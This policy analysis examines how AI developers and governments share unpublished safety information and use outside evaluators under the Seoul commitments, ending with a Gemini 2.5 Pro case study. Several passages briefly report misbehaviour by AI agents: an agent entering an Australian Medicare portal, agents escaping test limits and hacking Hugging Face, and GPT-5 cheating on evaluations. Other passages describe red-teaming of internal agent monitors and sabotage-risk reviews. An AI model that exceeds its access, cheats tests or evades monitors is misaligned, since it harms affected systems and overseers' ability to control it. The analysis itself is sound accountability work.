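In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their most recent models before release. The member took it as known that Google DeepMind had done so for Gemini 3. The minister, Narayan, declined to answer, saying on 14 January that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models AISI tests or can use, "due to commercial and security sensitivities" (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan 2026). He added that AISI "aims to publish results" where those sensitivities permit.

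These are nearly the same two grounds that companies have under paragraph VII, but the government is not a signatory and has not promised to weigh them against the benefit to society. Both grounds are good for an unreleased model, because confirming a test would reveal that the model exists and roughly when it will appear, and might draw hackers to the institute that holds it. But the question was about pre-release access to a model that had since been released. Competitors could already buy the product, and a plain yes or no would tell them very little.

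The refusal is a problem for people who rely on the government to check companies. They accept that a company withholds certain test results on the understanding that officials may see them. If they cannot learn whether officials had access to the model, they cannot tell whether anyone outside the company examined it. When AISI publishes no report, the company may have refused access, or AISI may have tested the model and found either nothing alarming or something too sensitive to publish.

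The government's best defence is that AISI depends on companies' goodwill. Nothing in the Seoul commitments obliges xAI or Meta to admit British testers, and a company might cooperate less if each request led to a public statement. This is a serious reason to withhold the details of a test. It is a weaker reason to withhold whether a company gave access, because companies that cooperated would usually have little to fear from disclosure, and secrecy mainly benefits those that refused.

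Two months later the minister disclosed part of what he had declined to confirm. In an answer of 18 March 2026, also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan wrote that AISI helps to find vulnerabilities in developers' models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had "addressed dozens of such issues before releasing their models". AISI could hardly have found these issues without some form of access before release, so the answer settles the January question in general terms for OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not identify the models, and the question remains open for xAI and Meta.

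The figure of "dozens" is evidence that the cooperation improves products, but poor evidence that those products are safe, because the answer omits how many issues AISI found, how serious they were, and whether any remained at release. The statement would still be true if AISI reported 40 weaknesses, a company fixed 36, and the remaining four were the most serious.

The member's question in March was whether the memoranda contained "specific, measurable deliverables". The minister named none, and his examples of progress came mostly from other work: Anthropic is building an AI assistant for government services, and OpenAI is working with the Ministry of Justice. The government buys from, or works alongside, the companies whose models its institute examines. That is a reason to want the results published, though it does not show that AISI is lenient with the companies.

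AISI does publish some test results. In November and December 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports named the models and gave findings by type of risk. They show that an institute can disclose a test after the model's release without an obvious loss of commercial or security secrets, which makes a general refusal to name models harder to justify.

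### What the American government discloses

The American record matters more for paragraph VII because the United States is the home government of most signatories. In 2026 the US government's role in the channel for sharing unpublished information grew, while the public came to know less about that channel.

CAISI first announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026 it had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities and had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so five American signatories had agreements. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The agreements let evaluators from other parts of government take part and allowed for testing in classified settings. Classified testing makes sense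 because officials may need secret knowledge about weapons to tell whether a model's answer would work.

The statement did not identify the models tested in the 40 evaluations. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department removed the statement's section on the xAI, Google and Microsoft agreements from its website in May without explanation. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil also noted in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that the details had disappeared.

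In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. On 26 June, Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports of this instruction with the White House's cyber and science directors. Members of the House also took up the matter. In August, Khanna (2026) wrote in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models.

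CAISI's earlier publications never fully replaced the missing information. For example, NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, and CAISI did not need its confidential cooperation to test the model. Such an evaluation can be useful to customers and other governments, but it does not show whether an American signatory gave its home government anything that it kept from the public.

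A second American channel opened in the same month that publication stopped. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners".

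These partners differ from the trusted actors at Seoul, who receive information so that somebody outside the company can examine what it has withheld. The partners include firms that run critical infrastructure, and they receive early access to a model so that they can prepare for it. A bank with early access may strengthen its own defences, but it has no particular reason to check whether the developer kept its promises.

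Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out treating the framework as a licence or permit. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned draft had given the government 90 days. The signed order's 30 days may be enough to run prepared tests, but they leave little time to examine a company's reasoning or repeat a long trial with human participants.

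The administration also kept the framework for this process from the public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, and that officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework as a whole, but a White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which leaves researchers and American allies to guess. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

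Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quoted, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Rules that are both secret and voluntary are worse for accountability than rules that are only one or the other. Officials could at least enforce secret rules if they were binding, and if voluntary rules were public, outsiders could notice which companies stayed away and embarrass them. When the rules are both, a company can decline to take part and the public may never hear of it.

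Hiding the benchmark has a security rationale, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an adversary might learn which attacks worry the NSA. That rationale does not apply to the procedure, because a foreign intelligence service would gain nothing from knowing which office receives a company's report or how many days it has to respond.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the criteria for covered models and decides which models meet them, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while cleared agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The extra step would take time and resources, which is awkward in a 30-day window,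 but it could detect errors without making the benchmark public.

CAISI's position became less certain over the year. In April its new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By the autumn it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

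Supporters of the change argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute its findings. The center currently publishes no reports, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the disagreement. An American company can therefore do what paragraph VII calls for by sharing everything it withheld from the public with the body its government appointed, but the public has no assurance that anyone independent read it.

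A home government can still be a powerful check. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. No journalist or researcher could have ordered that. But the department's power came from export law, not from the Seoul commitments. And people who know only that officials cited national security cannot judge whether the officials had good evidence, or whether they would act on similar evidence about a company they favored more.

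Modest disclosure would fix much of this in both countries. After a release, the government could publish the model's name, the dates when government testers had access, and whether the company handed over the information it had withheld from its public report. The government would not need to reveal that information. The public would then know whether the check took place, though it would still have to trust officials about the result.

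### When a model exceeds a company's own threshold

Private notice matters most when a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold the company set. The Seoul commitments do not specifically require the company to tell anyone. Paragraph IV requires a process for handling such a model, but a company could write one that doesn't include notifying its government.

OpenAI has no written requirement to notify authorities in this situation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company adopt measurable thresholds "with commitment to notify authorities when risk thresholds are crossed". OpenAI may well choose to notify them anyway, and its agreement with CAISI gives it a government body to contact. But without a written requirement, whoever is in charge at the time would have to decide, when news of the breach could delay a valuable product.

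The American order only partly fills this gap, because its classified threshold concerns cyber capabilities. A model that crossed a company's threshold for biological weapons would not become a covered frontier model as a result. Even for cyber capabilities, a model might cross the company's threshold but not the government's, or the reverse, and outsiders could not compare the two thresholds.

Google has put more in writing. Under paragraph 5.2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google aims to share information with government authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk to the public that Google has not mitigated. This aim is subject to a proviso that takes account of proprietary information.

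Under the Seoul text, commercial value is a reason to withhold information only from the public. Google's proviso makes it a reason to withhold information from governments as well. The concern behind the proviso is legitimate, since officials can leak documents or later take jobs with a competitor, but confidential handling would address it without leaving anything out. Officials would lose little if Google used the proviso to remove, for example, a model's design from a report on its dangerous abilities, but the report would be close to useless if Google removed the test results.

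Google also decides whether the conditions for giving notice are met, because it judges whether the model has reached the level and whether its own safeguards are adequate. A company that believes in its safeguards will rarely conclude that a serious risk remains. The paragraph is probably most useful for models that Google has built but not released, which outsiders might otherwise never hear about.

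In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern. If one company discovers a new way of defeating safeguards, the others can test for it before attackers try it on them. The agreement is a fuller version of the "information sharing" that signatories affirmed as a best practice at Seoul.

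The agreement is a poor substitute for telling a government. The term "trusted actors" is loose enough to include another developer, but companies would be least willing to send commercially sensitive information to a competitor. A competitor also has little reason to publicly question a release decision when it may soon make a similar one itself. The forum may work well for attack methods, which companies withhold because of the risk, since every member has an interest in stopping attacks.

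### The Medicare portal

In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government. As paragraph VII is worded, the delay probably did not break OpenAI's promise to share unpublished safety information with governments, though many people would expect that it did.

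Australia is not the home government of OpenAI or any other signatory. Taking part in the Seoul summit gave it no claim on the companies' commitments, so OpenAI would have had to choose to treat it as a trusted actor. Paragraph VII covers information on how a company implements paragraphs I to VI. An agent's unexpected behaviour is evidence that a safeguard failed, so an analysis of the cause would fit. It is doubtful that a warning that the agent had entered a particular system would also fit, though the system's owner needs that warning first. Finally, the text sets no deadline, so a company cannot breach it merely by giving notice late.

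The Seoul text contains no incident-reporting duty. The nearest passage, among the best practices in its opening paragraph, commits companies "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". That encourages outsiders to tell the company what they find, whereas information about the Medicare portal had to go from the company to outsiders.

British legislators faced the same gap. After OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan, by then minister for AI, on 4 September. She asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

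Paragraph VII links disclosure to the country where a company has its headquarters, which makes sense for secrets about how the company develops and tests a model. But an agent can cause harm in any country where it can enter a system. The government that most urgently needs to hear about an incident may therefore be one to which the company owes no private information under the Seoul commitments.

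## Using third-party evaluators and saying what they did

A company can also open its models and decisions to outside organisations that have no official role. Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, in the text AGORA reproduces, companies that assess risks "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", including those of independent third-party evaluators. Under paragraph VIII, companies will explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks.

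### What paragraphs I and VIII require

Paragraph I requires little of companies. The company decides what is appropriate and only has to consider the results of tests that somebody has run. If it admits no outside testers before a release, it has no outside results to consider at that point. It may get some later, since the paragraph covers a model's whole life and anyone can test a model that is on sale. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with developers and three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement.

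The opening passage of the commitments is firmer, listing "internal and external red-teaming" among the best practices that signatories affirmed their commitment to implement. A company that never uses outside testers therefore departs from a practice it endorsed, although the passage doesn't specify how often they should test or who they should be.

Paragraph VIII does not require companies to involve outsiders. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that outsiders "should be engaged" in all three kinds of assessment, but its summary omits the paragraph's words "if at all". Signatories "will" explain who is involved, so a company that answers "nobody" complies, while one that stays silent does not. Readers can hold the answer "nobody" against a company, but they can't conclude anything if it stays silent.

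A company needs to address risk, adequacy and adherence separately. A firm that tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is assessing risk. Someone who judges whether the company set sensible thresholds is assessing adequacy, and someone who checks whether it ran the tests it promised is assessing adherence. A company that names only the firms that tested its models has left out adequacy and adherence. In December 2025 METR found an accountability element in all twelve published frameworks, but it defined that element as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight, so a framework could qualify without identifying any outsider.

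It is less clear whether companies owe this explanation for every model or only for their general process. Paragraph VIII refers to "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", and one description of a process can cover many models. But the outsiders involved change from release to release. METR evaluated GPT-5, for example, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because of limited capacity.

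Paragraph VIII is better read as requiring a company to give a general account of how it involves outsiders and to keep that account accurate. If the company describes outside testing as part of its process, it has to disclose when it releases a model without any. The details of tests on a particular model belong under paragraph VII, because considering outside results is part of carrying out paragraph I. Since the exception covers paragraph VII but not VIII, a company with a good reason may withhold a tester's name, but it may not hide whether it uses outside testers. California's SB 53 removes the doubt for large developers by requiring them to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved when they deploy a new frontier model.

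### What a useful statement contains

A sentence such as "external experts tested the model" satisfies the wording of paragraph VIII as far as risk is concerned, but readers can do almost nothing with it. They need seven facts:

- the evaluator's name, to judge its skill and independence;
- the version it tested;
- the dates, which show whether the results arrived before the decision to release;
- the length of access;
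- the kind of access, including any limits and any internal information the company supplied;
- who paid, counting free use of the model as well as fees;
- who controlled what the evaluator could publish.

The kind of access largely determines what an evaluator can find out. The Future of Life Institute's survey distinguishes five levels. At the first, the evaluator uses the model as any customer would, with the usual filters on. At the second, the evaluator uses the same interface with the filters off. At the third, the evaluator gets a "helpful-only" model, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests. At the fourth, the evaluator can use an interface to retrain the model without safety checks, and at the fifth, the evaluator has direct access to the model's weights or internal activity.

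A report has to disclose time and query limits together. For example, a hypothetical evaluator has 200 tasks, wants ten attempts at each, and needs 100 queries per attempt, for a total of 200,000 queries. If the company allows 20,000 queries a day, the test takes ten days, which leaves four days of a two-week access period to read the results. If the company halves the daily limit, the test takes 20 days and the evaluator cannot finish in time. Readers could not distinguish these cases if the report disclosed only "two weeks of access".

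### What companies disclosed in 2026

The institute's 2026 index combines what companies said about outside testing in their model reports and in their answers to its survey. The table below shows its findings on four signatories.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | AISI | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, AISI and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular; four more for biosecurity work |
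| Version | Pre-release versions | Early versions and the final candidate | Nothing recorded beyond the model's name | Nothing recorded beyond the model's name |
| Longest continuous access | Nothing recorded | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Nothing recorded |
| Deepest access | With and without reasoning, and with the full chain of thought | Helpful-only model without filters | Filters off | Helpful-only model without filters |
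| Query limits | Nothing recorded | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Logging of evaluators' queries | Not specified | No retention on request, where feasible | None | Not specified |
| Payment | Not specified | Offered to all; some decline | Yes, for time spent | Not specified |
| Control of publication | AISI may publish after company review | Varies; OpenAI has the final say on its own report | Google has the final say on its own report | Not specified |
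| Tests finished before broad internal use? | Not specified | No | Not specified | Yes |

Of the five companies that returned the survey, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered every question on external testing. Meta described its evaluators, their access and the query limits. Anthropic answered only the questions about who tested the model and on what publication terms, but still received a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade of the nine companies. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

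Z.ai's "no" satisfies the risk-related part of paragraph VIII better than the silence of two other signatories. The institute found no outside testing specified in xAI's report on Grok 4.1 and no public mention of any by Mistral. Z.ai's answer is not quite complete, since the survey asked about organisations without financial or governance ties to the company, and a "no" could leave out paid contractors. The answer is also weak evidence of good practice, because Z.ai committed at Seoul to external red-teaming.

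OpenAI gave the fullest account, including the unflattering fact that outside evaluators finished their tests after staff across the company had begun using the model. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread. An AI agent working inside a company can reach code, computing power and unreleased models, so some of the harm that evaluators look for could occur before any customer has access. Paragraph I covers assessment before deployment, but the commitments do not define deployment, and OpenAI could argue that it means public release.

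In its answer on independence, OpenAI listed CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It listed Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio only as having no governance ties, which suggests that OpenAI pays them. A paid test can still be useful, and both OpenAI and Google wrote that payment never depends on the result. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid conflict with the company, and readers can take that into account only if the company discloses the payment.

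A company that logs evaluators' questions can learn what they test for and, deliberately or not, train later models to do well on the same questions. Google said it neither logs nor retains its exchanges with evaluators, although evaluators may agree to share some so that Google can assess and reduce risks. OpenAI deletes these exchanges on request, but warned that this is not always possible before the release of a new model.

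In the survey, Google also named three of its evaluators, which it had not done in the model card or for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also disclosed that it had made "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations without mentioning them in the card. Paragraph VIII does not specify where a company must explain itself, so an answer in a published survey counts. But readers should not have to depend on a non-profit's questionnaire, which a company may decline to return.

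### Who controls the evaluator's text

The survey form's options for publication arrangements included a promise, made in advance, to reproduce an evaluator's own report unredacted in the model card. None of the three companies that answered this question selected that option. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely if they test the released model on their own, but pre-release results fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI therefore has the most control over the evidence that could have influenced the release.

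METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, shows what evaluators get in return. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than usual, which allowed a more meaningful evaluation than for past models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. No outsider could have obtained the model's reasoning or the checklist answers by buying access to the finished product.

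OpenAI reviewed the text before METR published it. In its survey answer, OpenAI presented this as a case in which its redactions did not substantively change the evaluator's conclusions. It quoted a note by METR that most likely accompanied the GPT-5 report: "We did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone". METR added that it had made no other changes it considered problematic. Outside evaluators rarely comment publicly on a company's redactions, and this note is useful, but it does not rule out the removal of facts. Readers have to trust METR's judgement that any removals were acceptable.

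Similar terms applied ten months later. In its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval" of the post because of the sensitive information METR had received. METR also described most of what a reader needs to know about its access: it had the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tools, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire.

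A company that shares secrets has good reason to check that they are not published, and a lawyer can do that. Involving the communications team is harder to justify, because its usual concern is the company's reputation, which neither ground of the exception protects. A company also has more power when it can approve the whole text rather than only the confidential parts. If METR had refused a change, OpenAI could have withheld approval, and the public might have seen neither a report nor an explanation.

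METR tried a narrower arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read unpublished evidence. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, states that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies then approved which unpublished evidence could be made public. By that account, a company could withhold its unpublished evidence from the public but could not veto METR's conclusions.

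METR is funded by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. OpenAI does not regard such credits as a financial incentive. They are a much weaker tie than a fee, but losing them would affect an organisation that relies on them for its daily work. METR discloses them, so readers can decide how much weight to give them.

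### Checking whether a company follows its framework

Testing a model covers only the first subject of paragraph VIII. For adherence, the closest match is a compliance review, in which an independent outsider assesses whether a company follows its safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its application are good enough. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. When they wrote, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

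The paper rates six kinds of organisation that could do the work. Three of its five criteria separate them most clearly:

| Possible reviewer | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
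| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No candidate is strong on all three, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combinations, such as an accounting firm working with an evaluation firm. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and at least one of them is affiliated with METR, one of the firms they discuss. Since 2025, evaluation firms have gained some experience of reviewing companies' documents.

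The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. A reviewer may see security systems, release schedules and details of how the company develops its models, and thieves may target anything the reviewer stores badly. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Evaluators are targets too. METR's *Updates*, an index of its publications, records two incidents in 2026: attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and others systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

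Companies in other industries manage this risk by vetting reviewers much as they vet new staff, giving each reviewer only the files they need, and logging what each reviewer opens. The most sensitive papers can stay in a supervised reading room. A company can also choose which sources to share, and many of the useful ones are not very confidential. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts, descriptions of procedures and internal reports as low in confidentiality, approval emails and board minutes as medium, and test results, system logs and model weights as high.

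Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason to refuse a compliance review when reviewers can check compliance without a company's most secret material. Suppose a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release after seeing the test results. A reviewer can check the committee's membership and the dates of the results and the approval without learning how the company trained the model. Reviewers need the most secret material only to judge whether the tests were sound.

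Vague promises are harder to fix, because a reviewer would have to pass any company that wrote only that it "may" consult outside experts. Homewood and colleagues propose translating each promise into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their example, the controls for keeping a safety case accurate after release include assigning two staff members to monitor it and reviewing threats every quarter. The company would usually design the controls itself or pay a firm to do so, so it could set easy ones, but outsiders could notice this if the controls were published.

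Reviews can also give false reassurance. A reviewer that wants to keep a large client may be lenient, especially if it sells that client other services, and the client's employees may keep quiet because they fear their managers or would profit from a release. Private interviews, whistleblower protection and using a reviewer that does no other business with the company reduce these risks but do not remove them. Reviews also require fees and staff time, and because some of these costs are fixed, they burden small developers most.

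After a third-party review, a company could publish anything from nothing at all to a detailed report with planned corrections. Paragraph VIII rules out publishing nothing, because a company that keeps a review secret has not explained how outsiders take part in judging its adherence. The company must at least say that a review took place and what the reviewer did, which would satisfy the wording of paragraph VIII without telling the public the result. Nuclear power plants similarly keep the findings of peer reviews confidential but sometimes announce that a review has occurred. In the most thorough version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company publishes a summary report every year, gives details privately to key stakeholders, and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

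### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting an outsider comment on its reasoning. METR published five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Two assess reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people using it. The other three each assess a single section of a broader Risk Report, two on automated AI research and one on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

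In these reviews, the reviewer examines whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion about risk, but does not test a model or conduct a full compliance review. This is valuable because readers of the public report cannot assess the evidence in passages the company removed. The Future of Life Institute's index records no independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine companies' flagship models, which appears to conflict with METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report. However, the index's indicator concerns checks on the evaluations behind a particular model, while METR reviewed the company's overall case on automated research.

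A review helps check how companies use the exception only if the reviewer has read the material withheld from the public, gives an opinion on the redactions, and discloses whether the company could edit that opinion. Anthropic's current policy provides for the first two when it requires an outside review. The third matters just as much, as the terms of METR's work for OpenAI show. Late publication also limits the value of these reviews. METR's review of a section of the February 2026 report appeared on 8 May, and its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. By then the models were already in use, and the next regular report could be due soon.

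In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for the open-weight gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing both lets readers see which suggestions the company adopted, and a company could do this for any outside review without revealing how it builds its models.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators whether or not others did the same. Such evaluators work inside the company instead of testing a model that the company sends out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

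Embedding an evaluator inside the company could fix several weaknesses of the usual arrangement. The evaluator could observe a model before staff use it widely, see which tests the company ran but left out of its report, and learn whether anyone objected to a release. They could then report on adherence as well as risk. But daily contact makes it harder to stay detached, and the company controls the building, the computer accounts and probably the contract. An embedded evaluator who needs approval for every public sentence could not tell the public more than today's evaluators can, despite knowing more.

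Short visits of this kind had already begun. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. On 22 October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. The OpenAI report appeared after the pledges, but the Anthropic report shows that companies were admitting such visitors six months earlier, so the OpenAI exercise does not in itself show that the company has kept its promise. As of 5 November, METR's index contained no announcement of a lasting placement at either company, though both could have chosen another organisation.

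Paragraph VIII already gives outsiders a way to follow up. If embedded evaluators help assess risks or adherence, both companies owe the public an explanation of how, including who the evaluators are, what they may see and what they may publish without permission. If no evaluator has arrived, they should disclose that too.

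## Judging one release: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Five months later, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Neither side disputed that the commitments applied to the model. Google would have struggled to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a frontier model, as OpenAI could about GPT-4.1, because it had claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Nolan and Kahn, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

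### What happened, and when

*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, lists most of the dates. PauseAI is a campaign group whose British branch organised the parliamentarians' letter, but its dates fit Google's documents and the reports in Fortune and TIME.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model to the public with no safety report |
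| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that it ran internal tests before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explains that there is no report because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that Google has not answered whether British or American government institutes tested the model |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a model card that does not mention outside testing |
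| 28 April | 34 | Google adds test results on severe risks and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| 29 August | 157 | The parliamentarians publish their letter; Google names three testers to TIME and discloses that AISI received the model only after release |

The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, but TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both dated it to February.

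Doshi said that an experimental release lets Google put out a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch, when Google would publish a model card. But Google had already opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

Google's documents also suggest that little changed between the experimental release and the next one. The first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) calls the model a "Preview" but reports benchmark scores from the experimental version of 25 March. When Google revised the card on 9 May, it said that the model previously called "Preview" would now be called "Experimental (03-25)". As far as the documents show, then, the public had already been using the model for 22 days when Google published its card on 16 April.

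### Paragraph I: assessing risks before release

Under paragraph I, signatories assess risks before they deploy a model and should consider outside results "as appropriate". The commitments do not define deployment, so Google could argue that an experimental release does not count. That argument might work for a release at one of the stages Google (2025) described in its April 2025 report under the G7 code of conduct: first to internal testers, then to trusted outsiders, then to "a small portion of our user base". It fails for a model that all free users could open because, as the parliamentarians rightly told Google DeepMind's chief executive in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

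On the strictest reading, Google had to finish testing this particular model against the thresholds in its framework, and consider what outsiders had found, before 25 March. The published evidence does not show that it did. The statement to Fortune mentions only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". According to the model card, development evaluations track matters such as how often a model breaks content rules, and assurance evaluations are checks by staff outside the development team. Google lists its framework tests, which look for severe risks, separately.

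In the first card, Google listed the framework tests among activities held "prior to release", but it may have meant the preview release of 16 April. In the 9 May version, Google dropped "prior to release" from that passage and described the framework tests in a separate sentence. The change may be only editorial, but Google published no test dates that would settle the question.

Under the most lenient reading, any reasonable assessment counts, including an inference from an older model. Google made such an inference, writing that the Gemini 2.0 results "gave us confidence" that the newer model would probably stay below the critical levels. Google's alert thresholds exist to support such inferences, and this one proved correct when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found it below every critical level. However, the model crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so Google could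 no longer assume that its next models would stay below the critical level for that risk.

Outside results do not change this assessment much. AISI had the model only after release, and Google gave no dates for the three firms it named to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis). The record therefore contains no evidence that Google considered any outside result before 25 March. But the phrase "as appropriate" largely lets the company decide whether to consider such results.

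Google complied with paragraph I on the lenient reading, and on the strict one a breach is possible but unproven. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the results might be missing because Google had not finished testing, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the full launch (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). On the strict reading, only unfinished testing would breach paragraph I.

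### Paragraph VII: publishing what the tests found

A strict reading of paragraph VII requires a company to report on a model at release, but the paragraph sets no deadline, so a lenient reading allows a report a month later.

The card of 16 April would hardly satisfy either reading. It has seven pages, and its safety scores show only the change since Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content policies in text fell by 3.6 percentage points, but a reader cannot tell whether the rate dropped from 4% to 0.4% or from 30% to 26.4%. The card contains no results on severe risks. Google promised that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", and 12 days later it expanded the card to include one.

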